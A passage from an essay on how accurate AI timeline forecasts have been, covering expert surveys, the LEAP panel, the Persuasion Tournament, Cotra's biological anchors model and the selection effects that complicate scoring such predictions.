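An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and they don't know the reason. Before the occupations question, respondents had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one that machines would take over last. This may have reminded them of difficulties that are easy to overlook when thinking about "every task". Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions were about feasibility.

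Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for probabilities or years. AI Impacts gave half the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. For the tasks question, the first group's median was 34 years away (about 2057) and the second group's was 17 (about 2040). Nobody knows which form gives more accurate answers, so AI Impacts weights them equally, which gives the published date of 2047.

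Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps involve judgement. The 2116 forecast is especially sensitive to the choice of curve, because the fixed-years questions usually went no further than 50 years ahead.

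Professional forecasters can misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that this scenario best matched events. If they all expected a 23% minority to choose it, the probability they gave the scenario itself could be close to zero. The blogger titotal explained the error and the institute corrected it, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

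### LEAP and Sentinel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a recurring survey that began with 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy. LEAP also surveys the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). Its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included a question on AGI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results.

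To meet the definition, an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A system could meet this demanding standard and still fall well short of superintelligence.

The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year is 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the experts' forecast implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), and the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050.

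LEAP has also asked experts how important AI will be, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040. This is the closest LEAP comes to forecasting how capable AI will become, but the scale measures effects on society. The institute reports that the experts' expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Because the levels are ranks, that change has a clear meaning only if the steps between them are equal.

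The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

The forecasting group Sentinel expects superhuman AI much sooner than LEAP's experts expect AGI. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published in November 2026, nine days after the AI Futures Project's update, reported that Sentinel had moved its date from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz describes many people revising their dates that month in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. To the extent that these forecasters relied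 on the same assessment, their agreement provides little further evidence.

### How the Persuasion Tournament turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to debate extinction risk in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute published the tournament's first accuracy results in September 2025.

Superforecasters and experts both predicted lower scores than AI achieved on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think met the gold-medal standard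 with 35 points out of 42.

The superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3% probability, and the experts gave it almost four times that. Events with a 2.3% probability do sometimes happen, so this result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were wrong, but bad luck is a poor explanation for it and the three benchmark results together. The superforecasters had earned their title mainly on questions about politics and economics, and that skill did not carry over well to AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the superforecasters' forecasts of growth in training compute had already proved wrong.

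Later forecasts made the same kind of error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The table includes some of his examples and LEAP's results.

| Forecast | Forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 14% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro coding problems in 2026, and 33% in 2030 | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 33% shortly after the survey closed |
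| An 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |
| 97% on the FrontierMath benchmark in 2030 | Todd, 2025 | 94% in September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The coding result comes from only 15 problems. The new model solved five and earlier models had together solved three, so the improvement was smaller than it looks.

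Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published its model's computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers had expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of this kind. Todd reports that the median forecast in a December 2024 survey was about 2054. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve such a problem by 2040, and Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

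Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of the leading AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Events have so far moved somewhat more slowly than the scenario in *AI 2027*, whereas most surveys underestimated the pace of progress.

### Cotra's biological anchors

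In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI and when a developer could afford it, which gave a central date in the early 2050s.

Nobody knew how much computation would be required, so Cotra based her estimates on biology. One of her "anchors" combined the computation a human brain performs with a guess about the length of the tasks the AI has to learn from. Another was the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted the anchors and compared the result with the growth of effective compute.

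Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with correctly assuming that AI would improve mainly because developers used more computation, and with coming close in her forecasts of spending and the price of computation. The strangest anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out.

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI's help with AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. Their biggest error was expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200%. They had also overlooked that training runs were getting longer.

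Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that progress on a broad, difficult task would be slower than on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other input to her forecast.

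To see how much the growth rate matters, suppose that AGI needs a trillion times (10¹²) the effective compute of 2020. The time required is

12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

This would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth, which gives 2042, or less than 12 years at 10.7-fold growth, which gives late 2031. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model, the forecast date for AGI moved to 2030.

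By Crox's figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error in growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Newer estimates give a similar total but divide it into roughly fivefold growth in training compute and twofold growth from algorithms, which would attribute more than half the error to hardware. The total growth is therefore better established than how much of it came from algorithms or hardware.

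The model was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research had pointed out that the model used single values for key inputs where it needed ranges. The blogger nostalgebraist had warned that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly researched numbers, citing algorithmic progress as an example.

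Nobody has yet tested the predicted date of AGI itself. Crox checked how fast effective compute grew, which is measurable. The amount of effective compute that AGI requires is still a guess, and the new date of 2030 depends on that guess, as the old one did. When Astral Codex Ten writes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", it is comparing one forecast with others.

### Cotra's 2026 forecast

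Cotra made the same kind of error again this year. On 14 January 2026, she predicted the longest 50% time horizon any AI would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering "already feel much too conservative". Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

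METR's November figure was about 40 hours, and at the current pace it would reach a little over 50 by the end of December. METR has changed its task collection since January, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Cotra's first forecast was too low and her revised one was too high. A forecaster who knows about a past bias still has to guess how much to correct for it.

### Predictions that came too soon

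Well-known public predictions about AI have often been too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes a 1958 forecast by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

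AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent recent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. The others were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
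- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025

Some of the failed predictions were closer than others. Amodei was roughly right about the direction, though not the date, because Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by 2026. Todd judges that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Musk's prediction, the only one of the five about something close to superintelligence, was wrong about more than the exact timing, because no AI had surpassed people at everything by the end of 2025.

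### Why the errors point in different directions

Both lists are selective. The archive collects only failures, and the ledger tracks the "loudest" predictions. Confident predictions with early dates attract attention, so such lists include many forecasts that could only have been wrong by being too early. Few people remember the experts who said in 2020 that little would change, so their errors are less likely to be listed.

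A different selection effect makes the dates in surveys look too late. Suppose that researchers give 20 milestones a median date of 2030 and have no bias, so that ten will arrive before then. If four have arrived by the end of 2026, the dates for those four were too late. None of the other 16 dates can prove too early until 2030, so anyone who scores the survey in 2026 will find only dates that were too late. Some of the evidence about mathematics has this problem. The Millennium Prize forecasts could only have proved too late by now, though an error of more than two decades is still informative.

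The tournament is better evidence, because the organisers fixed the questions and deadlines in advance and the deadlines have passed. AI Impacts' early surveys, which are old enough to check, have a more mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts six milestones that researchers expected too early and six that they expected too late. In 2022, experts' median date for AI to sort unfamiliar objects into classes was 2025, although AI had already done it in 2021.

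There are also fewer independent tests than there appear to be. If 20 forecasts were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, all 20 would be too low only once in about a million cases. But the answers to questions about AI are correlated. If each pair of forecast errors has a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 20 and ρ = 0.5, this is fewer than two. Todd names a likely common cause. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and many forecasters assumed a pace somewhere between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so they were wrong about almost everything at once. Had progress returned to the old trend, the same people would probably have been too optimistic about almost everything.

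Forecasters can also learn, so their past bias is a poor guide to their next error. Todd says that his forecasts improved after he corrected for the faster trend. The superforecasters who predicted too slow a pace in 2022 now give slightly earlier dates than LEAP's experts, both for AGI and for eight-hour tasks. On Metaculus, the date for general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 between 2021 and 2022, and to 2033 a year later, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from If Anyone Builds It. By 2026 it was November 2030, a much smaller shift over three years than the 12-year shift between 2021 and 2022.

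Forecasters probably underestimated AI's progress on well-defined tasks between 2022 and 2026. This justifies giving some extra weight to early dates, especially for milestones that resemble those tasks, but not moving every forecast of superintelligence earlier by a fixed number of years.

### Looking further ahead

Most of these scored forecasts looked one to three years ahead. For longer periods, the best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which examined tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts about politics and economics. On average, the experts did little better than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance at about five years ahead.

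Tetlock's more recent work is less discouraging. He and several colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over decades on some subjects. However, the team deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, unlike AI.

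Cotra's record is also mixed. After five years, her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were nearly right because they followed steady trends. Her date for transformative AI was 30 years away, and she based it on both those trends and an estimate of the computation needed to train such a system, which nobody could measure.

Skill at predicting benchmark scores is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict AI abilities beyond the human range. A forecaster who expects a test score to rise from 40% to 90% in a year can draw on earlier scores and similar tests. Benchmark scores also stop at 100%, and the questions usually have answers that people already know. In the Persuasion Tournament, forecasters who were more accurate in the short run did not hold noticeably different views of long-run extinction risk from the rest, so short-run accuracy can't settle the disagreement about that risk.

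We can test forecasts of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence only once, after AI first reaches the human level. That test would settle Metaculus's question of how many months the gap lasts and AI Impacts's question of whether "vastly better" AI follows within two years, but none of these groups has asked its forecasters to estimate, in any measurable unit, how far AI will exceed people.
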